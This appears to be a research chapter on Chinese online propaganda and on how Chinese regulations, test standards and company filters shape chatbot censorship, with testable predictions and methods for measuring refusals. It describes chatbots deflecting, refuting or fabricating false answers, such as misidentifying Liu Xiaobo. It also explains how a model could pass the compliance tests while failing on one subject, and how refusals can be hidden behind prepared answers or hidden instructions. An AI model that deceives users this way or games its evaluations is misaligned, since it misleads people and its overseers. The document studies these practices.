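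The posts almost never argued with anyone. King and colleagues found none in a random sample of 200 that debated a critic or taunted a foreign country. They estimated that about 80% of the whole collection was cheerleading, such as "I love China" or tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Much of the rest praised officials or policies without responding to anyone.

Employees might have reported only their most respectable work, so the researchers also examined everything posted by the Weibo accounts named in the emails. Argument rose to only 6% of posts. They then looked for similar accounts in a random sample of 100 other counties, where argument and taunting together made up about 8% of posts.

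Ordinary users looked for the wrong kind of post when they tried to spot members of the 50-cent party. King and colleagues examined posts by people whom others had accused of belonging to it and found that 65% were arguments or taunts. The accused included a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank. Cheerful posts about the motherland attract less suspicion, so this kind of flooding is hard for readers to detect.

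### Distraction or routine propaganda

King and colleagues infer that the posts are meant to distract people, especially from events that might bring them together offline. The timing supports this. After deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office circulated popular posts about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to its superiors hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of Xi Jinping's. On this view, flooding, like deletion, targets the potential for collective action.

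The biggest burst, over 18,000 posts about martyrs and heroes, appeared around Qingming, the spring festival for honouring the dead. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has been a focus for protest, but this burst is weaker evidence because a propaganda office would probably write about martyrs that week even if nobody ever protested. They acknowledge that some of the cheerleading could be routine work by officials with little motivation to do better, and they did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

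The state-owned *Global Times* responded to an early draft of the study with an editorial defending the government's "public opinion guidance". The researchers took this as tacit confirmation of their findings. The newspaper wrote that Chinese society generally agreed such guidance was needed, but among Weibo posts that took a side, 63% were critical and 30% supportive.

### How one district became 448 million posts

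The study's best-known estimate, which King and colleagues scaled up from Zhanggong, is that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the leaked emails over one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All fabricated posts in Zhanggong | Multiply by 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | Divide by about 290,000 users | 0.531 |
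| Posts in Jiangxi province | Multiply by about 20 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | Divide by 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | Multiply by 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The second step multiplies the total by five, based on Weibo accounts that seemed to exist only for propaganda. The researchers counted an account as one of these if it had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post by the district government. They found 1,031 such accounts in Zhanggong, of which 202 were in the emails, and assumed that the emails had captured the same fraction of all fabricated posts. But these accounts had produced only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts, so the multiplier for the whole operation comes from accounts that wrote less than 2 percent of the leaked posts.

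The rules could also pick up ordinary people with few followers. To check, King and colleagues sent private messages to suspected accounts around the country, complimenting the owner's writing and asking about experience with opinion guidance. Of those who answered, 59% said they had such experience, compared with 57% of the known propagandists from the emails and 19% of other users. This is good evidence that most of the suspects really were propagandists, although only 6.5% of the people messaged replied.

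The later steps assume that the rest of China produces fabricated posts at Zhanggong's rate. The district may be unusual, because it was part of the territory Mao Zedong's Communists governed in the 1930s and emphasizes that history. King and colleagues showed that propaganda accounts in other counties post similar content, but that doesn't imply they post a similar amount. The estimate could also be too low, since the police and the Communist Youth League may run their own operations.

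The arithmetic is also inconsistent. If Jiangxi produces posts at the same rate per user as Zhanggong, the rate should stay at 0.531. It rises to 0.7255 because the calculation multiplies by one count of Jiangxi's internet users and then divides by a smaller one. Using either count throughout would give a national total of about 328 million. King and colleagues offer no margin of error and invite others to adjust their assumptions, so "hundreds of millions" is a safer reading than 448 million.

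Even the higher figure is small compared with everything else people post. The researchers estimate that just over half of the fabricated posts went to government websites, leaving 212 million among about 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or roughly one in 380. (They give one in 178, which seems to count all 448 million.) Posts this rare can crowd out a subject only if they appear together, which may be why they came in bursts.

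### Scripted news and the competition for readers

The state also places its own text in newspapers. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied what they call scripted propaganda, articles that the government writes and newspapers have to reprint with light changes. On 90% of days between 2012 and 2022, the vast majority of Party newspapers carried at least some scripted propaganda. Commercial newspapers printed it too.

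*Speaking with One Voice*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the scripted share of newspaper front pages rose from 7% in 2012 to 20% in 2021, and that newspapers increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word. Around sensitive political events, more than half of all articles were scripted. Over 60% of the scripts dealt with nationalism and politics and about 20% with crime and crises, but some covered everyday matters where readers would hardly expect a government line.

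Scripts also reached readers who avoided Party newspapers. About 10% of the articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular commercial news site, were scripted between 2012 and 2019. Readers who compare several outlets may mistake repeated government text for independent confirmation, and the same repetition can carry over into a language model's training data. Researchers can use near-identical articles in many newspapers as evidence of common authorship, but someone who reads only one newspaper can't make that comparison.

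The growth of scripted news fits the shift from bans to guidance that Tai found in the propaganda directives. Printing the official account of a crisis leaves a newspaper less room for an independent one, without anyone having to delete anything.

The government can't rely on people choosing to read state-made content, so it has to attract them. Lu and Pan's *Capturing Clicks* studied the titles of 197,303 propaganda posts that 213 city governments published on WeChat under their own names. The officials who run these accounts are under heavy pressure to show results, because their superiors rank them by measures such as views and likes. They sometimes publish lifestyle tips to draw people in, but they rely more on clickbait, titles that tease readers into opening the post. Unlike a lifestyle tip, a clickbait title attracts readers without taking up space that could have gone to propaganda.

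## What Chinese rules require of a chatbot

Chinese platforms have long worked under laws so vague that each company had to decide what to delete. Chatbot developers get more detailed instructions, some with pass marks. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A technical standard sets out how a company can check that it complies.

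### Duties in the Interim Measures

Article 4 requires chatbot services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", 12 official ideals that include patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, along with obscenity, violence and harmful false information. The Measures don't define these terms, so companies have to guess what harms the nation's image.

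A company is also more directly responsible for its chatbot's answers than for its users' posts. On Weibo, users write the posts and the company's job is to remove them. Article 9 makes a company that provides a chatbot responsible as the producer of the content.

| Duty | Article | Part of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use lawfully obtained data and models, and improve the data's accuracy and diversity | 7 | Pretraining and post-training |
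| Give the people who label training data clear rules, and check their work | 8 | Mainly post-training |
| Stop or remove illegal content | 14 | Output filter |
| Correct the model, for example by further training | 14 | Post-training |
| Warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law | 14 | User accounts |
| Carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator | 17 | The whole service |

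A platform can deal with a forbidden post by deleting it, but a chatbot provider that finds illegal content must also correct the model and report the incident to the authorities. The rules don't mention retrieval, so the provider can choose how to keep forbidden pages out of answers that draw on search results, but it is still responsible for those answers.

The security assessment and filing apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The second phrase resembles collective-action potential, though it describes a whole service rather than a message. Regulators can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, a power that outside researchers lack. The Measures refer to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, for most penalties, but regulators can also suspend a service that refuses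 to make corrections.

### The technical standard

The first version of the standard was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies were to assess themselves against it and submit a report when they filed. For an in-house assessment, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report, so those people had reason to worry about the results.

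GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but this one is meant to support filing and testing, so a developer that wants to release a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

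The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include criticism of the government or organising a protest, but a cautious company could classify criticism as harming the national image and organising a protest as undermining social stability.

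| Item | Minimum or limit |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Questions for testing whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | At least 95% |
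| Refusals of questions it must not refuse | At most 5% |
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a source of training data | At most 5% |
| Acceptable items in the filtered training data | At least 96% when people check, 98% when software does |

These figures are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. In the 2025 text, the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on training sources are firm requirements, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessment.

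The standard contains no keywords or test questions, so each company has to write its own. The keyword library needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks to core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500 entries, and the company can choose the other 7,500 as it likes. Two companies could both comply with lists that barely overlap, as the lists of Chinese chat programs did years earlier.

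### How many wrong answers a model can give

Suppose a developer tests its model with the smallest samples that the standard allows.

| Test | Questions drawn | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | 15 answered |
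| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | 15 refused |

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is under control on any particular subject, because all its failures could concern that subject. Incitement of separatism and threats to social stability together count as one of the 31 risks, and the bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on that risk. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that got all 25 wrong would have only a quarter of the failures it is allowed. The refusal test has the same weakness. Its bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each risk, so a draw of 300 would include about 12. A model could answer all 12 and still pass if it refused nearly everything else.

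The 90% pass mark applies to what the model writes before any further processing, so a company can't reach it by adding an output filter to a model that often gives forbidden answers. It has to change the training data or the post-training instead. It is less clear whether a prompt blocked by an input filter would count as a refusal, since the standard refers only to the model's refusal rate.

A model can pass while giving unacceptable answers to as many as one test question in ten, which gives companies another reason to add filters. The standard requires companies to check what users type, using keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) or other means. It has no equivalent rule for checking the answers of ordinary online services, although the duty in the Interim Measures to stop illegal content has much the same effect.

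### The penalty for refusing too much

A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions. Developers are supposed to limit refusals to questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

The questions that a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore can't comply by having its model decline all questions about Chinese politics. The developer has to train the model to give answers that avoid all 31 risks, and the official account is the obvious source for them. The rule gives developers a reason to replace some refusals with approved statements or deflections, which are harder for users to recognise as censorship.

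The strength of this pressure depends on the questions, which the company writes. It could fill the political part of the list with easy questions, such as how many provinces China has. The standard doesn't specify whether a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 belongs on the list of questions to refuse or the list to answer, and a company could leave it off both.

### Limits on training data

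Before collecting from a website or other source, a developer has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content carries any of the first 29 risks, the developer can't use the source. The developer has to repeat the check after collection and then filter all the data. Finally, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and up to 160 of the 4,000 may fail.

How the 5% limit applies depends on how the developer classifies content. A foreign newspaper that occasionally covers Chinese dissidents might qualify as a source, with those articles filtered out afterwards, while a site about human rights in China would almost certainly fail. The standard lets developers train on foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no ratio.

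The 2024 document also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which could have excluded many foreign news sites. The 2025 standard has no such clause. The ban may have moved to a companion standard that the same two agencies issued in April 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had not found a public copy of the final text.

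In 2024 TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company instead sets its own threshold and announces it. A researcher who asks a series of sensitive questions may lose access partway through, at a point that may differ between services.

### Filing and government tests

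The state also tests the models itself. A *Financial Times* report of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes a mandatory government review of models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others. Officials asked each model a series of questions, many of them about sensitive topics and Xi Jinping, and also examined the training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. These questions aren't public. They could make companies' chatbots more alike than the published standard would, because companies that write different test questions must still satisfy the same regulator.

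Agencies now help companies pass the test, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. If the title refers to the standard's bank of 2,000 questions, "ideological" is a loose description, because only 400 of them have to concern core socialist values, a category that includes pornography.

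Some developers also report scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, Chinese exam-style tests with sections on Party ideology. One question asks for the only source of Hong Kong's autonomy, and the correct answer is authorisation by the central government. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, notes that these tests have no legal force and seem to come from university researchers. ChatGPT scored higher on the ideology sections than a model built by Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu. A high score therefore shows that a model can give the official answer on a test, but not that it will do so when a user asks an open question.

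The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved about 40 models and applications by early 2024, according to Yu. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features had registered with the regulator's local offices, a simpler process for products that use a model someone else has already filed. Registrations are growing faster than filings. At the end of June there were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

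Apps must display the name of the filed model they use, with its filing or registration number. Outside testers can use this to check whether two apps that refuse the same question are running the same model.

### Campaigns against AI misuse

In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts (Jiang, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, 2025). Shanghai's branch alone had already reported removing 820,000 posts and 2,700 AI agents (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). Either Shanghai accounted for most of the national totals or the offices counted differently, so the figures are a poor measure of how much illegal content there was.

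The Shanghai office told platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. Its targets included unregistered services, tools that undress people in photographs, and cloned faces and voices. During the same campaign, BaiChuan decided to drop questionable data sources, which is closer than these removals to controlling the information a model can draw on.

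A second campaign began in April 2026 and initially targeted unfiled models and weak filtering. Its first phase removed or penalised more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator named several companies that had made changes:

| Company | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Checked apps in its store for filing and for labels on AI-generated content |
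| Alibaba | Improved keyword blocking and the matching of content against known violations |
| Zhipu | Built a review model that can catch a user whose intent changes over several messages |
| MiniMax | Blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software |
| DeepSeek | Added checks for abnormal data during collection and preparation, to stop others from planting malicious samples |

The makers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot also vetted their raw training data more strictly and restricted forbidden outputs, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a statement on the second phase of the campaign. The regulator described each change in a sentence or less, and outsiders can't check most of them.

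The seven kinds of violation that the regulator publicised in September 2026 included fake disaster footage, AI remakes of classic novels and harmful videos of children. None involved a chatbot giving a forbidden political answer. The regulator might prefer not to advertise such answers, so their absence doesn't prove that they are rare or go unpunished. We can therefore learn very little about political censorship from the campaign totals.

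### Services abroad and downloadable models

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it. Foreign companies can also comply. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops by November 2026, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

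The Measures do not cover a Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to users abroad, or an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the mainland public. A company may still run the same model at home and abroad to save the cost of training two, and its foreign users then get answers from a model built to pass Chinese tests.

The Measures don't mention open-weight models. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't clearly count as providing a service, and someone in Berlin who downloads them has no duties under Chinese law. A company that builds the same model into a public app in China becomes a provider and has to meet all the requirements. In 2024 TC260 also required such a company to use a model that had already been filed, but the 2025 standard omits this requirement.

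The rules can still indirectly affect a downloaded model if its developer trained it to pass the 90% test for a Chinese service before publishing the parameters.

For services that run on a phone or other device, the 2025 standard requires some of the filtering to happen on the device too. The provider has to install software that checks the model's answers with tools such as a keyword library, keeps a log, and updates the keywords whenever the device is online. Researchers could look for these keyword lists in the same way they extracted word lists from chat programs in the 2010s. Three of the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

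## How to turn the record into testable predictions

The same regulator oversees chatbots and social media in China, and the law holds companies responsible for both. Pan and Xu describe the chatbot rules as an extension of the existing censorship system. Many of the companies are also the same. Ablove and colleagues point out that Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had spent years developing keyword filters and human review. The comparison is weaker for DeepSeek and Moonshot, newer companies that had no social network to censor, though they face the same penalties.

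### Where the comparison breaks down

Patterns in platform censorship, such as stricter treatment of one kind of request than another, can carry over to chatbots, but percentages can't. Researchers can calculate the share of posts that censors deleted because a platform holds a finite number of them, whereas nobody can list every question that people might ask a chatbot. Liu and colleagues point out that a chatbot's restrictions apply to requests in every possible wording and cover tasks that moderators never had to consider, such as drafting a petition. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the researcher chose, and can't meaningfully be compared with the 13% of posts that censors deleted in 2011.

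Answers also vary from one run to the next, so a researcher who asks a question only once or twice can easily mistake chance for policy. Pan and Xu asked most of their models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When a chatbot refuses a question, only the person who asked sees the refusal, while many people can notice a missing post. Censors also seem to care how many people would see the content itself. *One App, Two Systems* (Citizen Lab, 2016) tested 26,821 keywords in one-to-one WeChat chats. WeChat blocked only the name "Falun Gong", in simplified and traditional characters, and two months later even that got through. A conversation with a chatbot is at least as private, so a state that worried only about crowds would have little reason to censor it. The company that runs the chatbot has more reason, because it is legally the producer of the answer and the user can publish a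 screenshot.

Finally, a developer that publishes an open-weight model can't recall the copies or add a new forbidden subject to them, whereas a platform can delete a post years after it appeared. Restrictions in a model's parameters can also spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 carried over to models distilled from it, meaning models trained on its answers.

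### Seven predictions

These seven predictions follow from the older record of internet censorship and from the rules. They don't draw on published tests of chatbots, because predictions fitted to those results would prove nothing.

| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies will differ widely in strictness | Some services block or refuse several times as many of the same questions as others | All services block or refuse nearly the same share |
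| 2. Chatbots will refuse help with organising more than criticism | More refusals for organising a rally than for writing an opinion, even when the rally supports the government | Refusals depend on whether a request favours the government, and organising makes no difference |
| 3. Liability will make companies block more than the state's own priorities need | Services block neutral questions on subjects that state media cover openly | Blocking stays within subjects that the state also suppresses elsewhere |
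| 4. Filters outside the model will handle what must be certain or change within hours | Identical blocks on every run, and new blocks within hours of an event | The model alone withholds the same answers just as reliably and as soon |
| 5. Training and search will carry the state's preferred account | Answers repeat official wording more in Chinese than in other languages, or more with search switched on | Neither the language nor search makes a difference |
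| 6. Controls will deter ordinary users and not determined ones | Most people give up after a refusal, but persistent testers get an answer | Persistent testers fail too, or most ordinary users get round the controls |
| 7. Users inside and outside China will meet different controls | Mainland and foreign accounts meet different blocks on the same model | Both kinds of account meet the same blocks |

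### What companies will block

The prediction that companies will differ rests mainly on MacKinnon's test of 15 blog services, and vague instructions help explain why they would. China Digital Times quotes a former Weibo employee who said that "even the Ministry of Agriculture" could order the company to remove posts. A colleague who attended government meetings came back with "some very vague orders". Chatbot companies must meet numerical pass marks, which should make them more alike, but they write their own test questions. The regulator also has a growing number of services to supervise. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives a total of 611 filed services for November 2025, and the regulator's own total was 1,245 by the end of October 2026.

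A fair comparison needs models released at about the same time. ChatGLM, one of the four Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, so its leniency may be due to its release date rather than its developer.

The prediction about organising comes from the 2014 experiment by King and colleagues, in which human censors singled out posts about collective action and automatic filters did not. A chatbot controlled only by keywords should therefore treat a complaint and a call to protest much alike. A trained model can tell them apart, so the prediction applies mainly to post-training.

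The most useful test is to ask a chatbot for help with a lawful rally in support of the government. A chatbot that avoids only criticism should help, but one that avoids helping people organise should refuse. Liu and colleagues included such requests in their experiment. Location should matter too, because King and colleagues found no censorship of posts about collective action that took place outside mainland China. A chatbot that follows the same pattern should help with a petition in Toronto and refuse to help with the same one in Shanghai.

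WeChat's response to the coronavirus is a good reason to expect companies to block too much. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) found that WeChat blocked neutral information as well as criticism. According to the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*, 51 of the blocked keyword combinations referred to official policies that news media available in mainland China had reported. One paired centralised quarantine with the Wuhan lockdown. Outsiders don't know whether WeChat acted on its own initiative or under orders. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, likewise describe the censorship system's blunt reactions to the 2017 Party congress.

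A company that risks punishment for what it lets through, but not for what it blocks, will tend to block too much, which legal scholars call collateral censorship. The main evidence against this comes from Miller, who found that Weibo disobeyed 16% of the government's directives because it worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Chatbot companies also compete for users, and the technical standard limits how many ordinary questions their models can refuse. The older record is mixed, but over-blocking still seems more likely than not because the companies are now liable for their own products' output.

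Spillover from political censorship into harmless questions could be real but rare. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put purely financial questions to eight Chinese models and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the documents that came with the question. Kimi K2.6, when accessed through its developer's own service, also refused six questions about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

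This prediction is hard to test because researchers can't observe the state's priorities directly. Coverage in state media is a reasonable substitute, since the state presumably doesn't need to hide what its own newspapers print.

### Where companies will put the controls

Suppose a chatbot receives a million sensitive prompts and its model gives forbidden answers to 5% of them, or 50,000. To cut that number to 500 by training alone, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate from 5% to 0.05%. A filter that catches 99% of the forbidden answers achieves the same result without changing the model. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 950,000 answers, users lose 9,500 harmless ones, which a company that could lose its app may well accept.

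The calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail on different prompts. Someone who disguises a forbidden name may get past both, and then the filter will catch fewer than 99%. The filter should still do well on questions from people who aren't trying to evade it.

Platforms also change their filters quickly. On 30 December 2019 doctors in Wuhan tried to warn the public about a new virus, and the live-streaming platform YY began blocking related keywords the next day. It added 45 keywords, then removed five of them in February, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they’re true*. Weibo could react within hours. In January 2013 the publisher of the *Beijing News* threatened to resign rather than reprint an article. Logs obtained by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) include an order from the same day that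 the news "must be completely killed". A leaked notice from Weibo's parent company, quoted in CPJ's *Challenged in China*, required the deletion of harmful posts within five minutes.

A developer can't retrain, test and release a model that fast. Retraining is also a poor way to impose a temporary block, because undoing a trained refusal takes more training, whereas a censor can remove a keyword in moments. WeChat blocked some coronavirus terms for days and others for months, and it later unblocked the combination of "coronavirus" with the name of the US disease control agency.

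| Method | Cost to the company | Speed of change | Reliability | Visibility to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Low to edit, though they run on every message | Minutes to hours | High for known words, low for disguised ones | High, unless a bland answer hides the block |
| Retrieval | Low if the search engine is already censored | Hours | Affects only answers that use search | Low |
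| Post-training | Moderate | Days to weeks | Varies with wording and chance | High for refusals, low for deflections |
| Pretraining | Very high to repeat | Months | Low for any single question | Very low |

The times are rough estimates, but the order is fairly certain. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *State media control influences large language models* that training many models from scratch on different mixtures of data is prohibitively expensive. They also cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model.

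Pretraining is a poor way to block an answer, but it could have the same effect as flooding at no extra cost to the company. Governments publish their material for free, while many producers of high-quality text are making theirs harder to collect. Qin and colleagues estimated that 600,000 government-affiliated accounts wrote 4% of Weibo's posts about politics and economics. Weibo users could scroll past those posts, but a chatbot gives its user a single answer that may draw on them without showing where its claims came from. Search can have a similar effect if state media fill the top results.

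This prediction is hard to test on Chinese chatbots, because their developers can also teach them the official account in post-training. Foreign models are a better test. OpenAI, for example, doesn't have to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so if its models' answers are also more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, their training data is a more likely cause. But the data might be favourable because people who write in Chinese hold different views, rather than because the state wrote it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the effect of state-written articles with that of other Chinese text.

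### Whom the controls will affect

The studies of VPN use suggest that small obstacles will deter most chatbot users too. Rephrasing a question is easier than installing a VPN, so ordinary users may try it once or twice, but a service can discourage repeated attempts. Pan and Xu found that when certain prompts led Ernie Bot to suggest changing the subject, it also erased the previous conversation from their chat history. They warn that users who repeatedly ask blocked questions may have their accounts suspended.

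Outsiders can test whether a persistent user gets an answer, but only the company knows how many people give up after a refusal. To test that half of the prediction, researchers would have to recruit ordinary users and watch what they do, as Chen and Yang did with students and VPNs.

The prediction that mainland and foreign users will face different controls rests mainly on evidence from WeChat. Its filter depends on the phone number a user registered with, according to Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), though it may once have depended on the network instead. In May 2013 Citizen Lab found that an account with a US phone number triggered the filter for "Falun Gong" on a Chinese network but not on an American one. By December an account with a mainland number triggered it even on a Canadian network. LINE, a Japanese company's chat app, also turned on its keyword filter only for accounts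 with mainland numbers.

A researcher who only changes networks could therefore miss the difference. Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbots' filters were much the same from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but their comparison can't show what filtering a user with a mainland account would encounter. A proper test needs a mainland phone number, which is tied to its owner's identity card, and could put that person at risk.

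If a company runs the same model everywhere, any difference between the two accounts should appear mainly in the filters and search, because the model's training is the same for all users. Researchers also need to use the same access route for both accounts. In the study of financial questions, refusals depended on the access route as well as the model, so two foreign users of the same model could face different controls.

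### Why the controls may become quieter

The most serious objection is to the prediction about filters. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, argue that censorship is most likely to drive people to evasion tools when it is sudden and blunt. A vanishing answer is both, so companies could replace visible blocks with deflections as training improves. Pan and Xu think chatbot censorship is already hard to recognise, because the user usually gets some reply, even if it is only an apology or a false statement.

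WeChat used to tell users that a blocked message "could not be sent due to local laws, regulations, and policies". By June 2016 it still blocked messages but no longer notified the sender or the recipient. A chatbot company could hide its filter in a similar way by having it trigger a bland prepared answer. A tester might mistake this for a deflection by the model, but a prepared answer should be identical each time the tester repeats the question.

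Companies can also censor a model quietly by attaching a hidden instruction to every prompt, for example to avoid a subject that has just appeared in the news. This takes minutes and is faster than retraining, but the model may not always follow the instruction. Even a failure rate of 0.01% would produce 100 forbidden answers in a million sensitive prompts.

The objection is therefore strongest for old subjects such as Tiananmen Square in 1989, because developers have had years to train their models to deflect questions about them. It is weaker for breaking news, when a company has only hours to react and little chance to test what the model will write. If models without filters handled breaking news as reliably as filters do, the prediction would fail there too.

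## Checking whether chatbots refuse what platforms delete

The simplest way to test what companies block is to ask their chatbots about subjects that Chinese censors have already removed elsewhere. A count of refusals means little on its own, because a chatbot may be cautious about every country's politics, or may give a false answer instead of refusing.

### Choosing the questions

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from three records of Chinese censorship: events that King and colleagues had found censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's China reports for 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Each question asks the chatbot to "tell me about" a subject, such as the journalist Gao Yu, the 2011 protests in the village of Wukan or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Using existing records stops researchers from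 picking only subjects on which they expect a chatbot to fail. But Pan and Xu wrote the list in June 2023, so it contains nothing more recent.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the Dalai Lama. This covers each subject in much more detail, but the questions depend on an American model's predictions of what China censors.

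The harmless questions should resemble the sensitive ones as closely as possible. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired each question about China with one about a similar event elsewhere. Tiananmen was paired with the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. If a model avoids only the Chinese half of these pairs, general caution about state violence can't fully explain it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reduces each sensitive prompt to its topic and asks the model whether it can answer questions about that topic. That wording contains nothing harmful, so the study counts a refusal as censorship.

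These comparisons can change how we interpret a refusal rate. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested 19 models, Claude Opus 5's refusals look like general caution, because it complied with 83% of requests involving claims critical of China and 70% of those involving harmless political claims. The 70% figure alone might have suggested censorship.

Repeating each question many times can't make up for having too few questions. Frank first screened 46 models with eight pairs of questions and then with 32. On eight pairs, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects far more than Western ones, with a gap of 88 percentage points. On 32 pairs, the gap was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western questions more by 50 points on eight pairs, but the Chinese ones more by 74 points on 32. With eight questions, a single answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

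### Sorting the answers

Pan and Xu separate refusals from "completely inaccurate" answers, meaning those that leave out the key parts of a correct answer. They found three kinds of inaccurate answer, which they call avoidance (a form of deflection), refutation and fabrication.

| Answer | What it does | Example from a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Openly declines | Apologises and says that it can provide only objective information |
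| Avoidance | Leaves out what the user asked for | Describes internet censorship as lawful management and never mentions the Great Firewall |
| Refutation | Disputes the question | Says that no official information in China shows Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist |
| Fabrication | Invents a false answer | Describes the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology |

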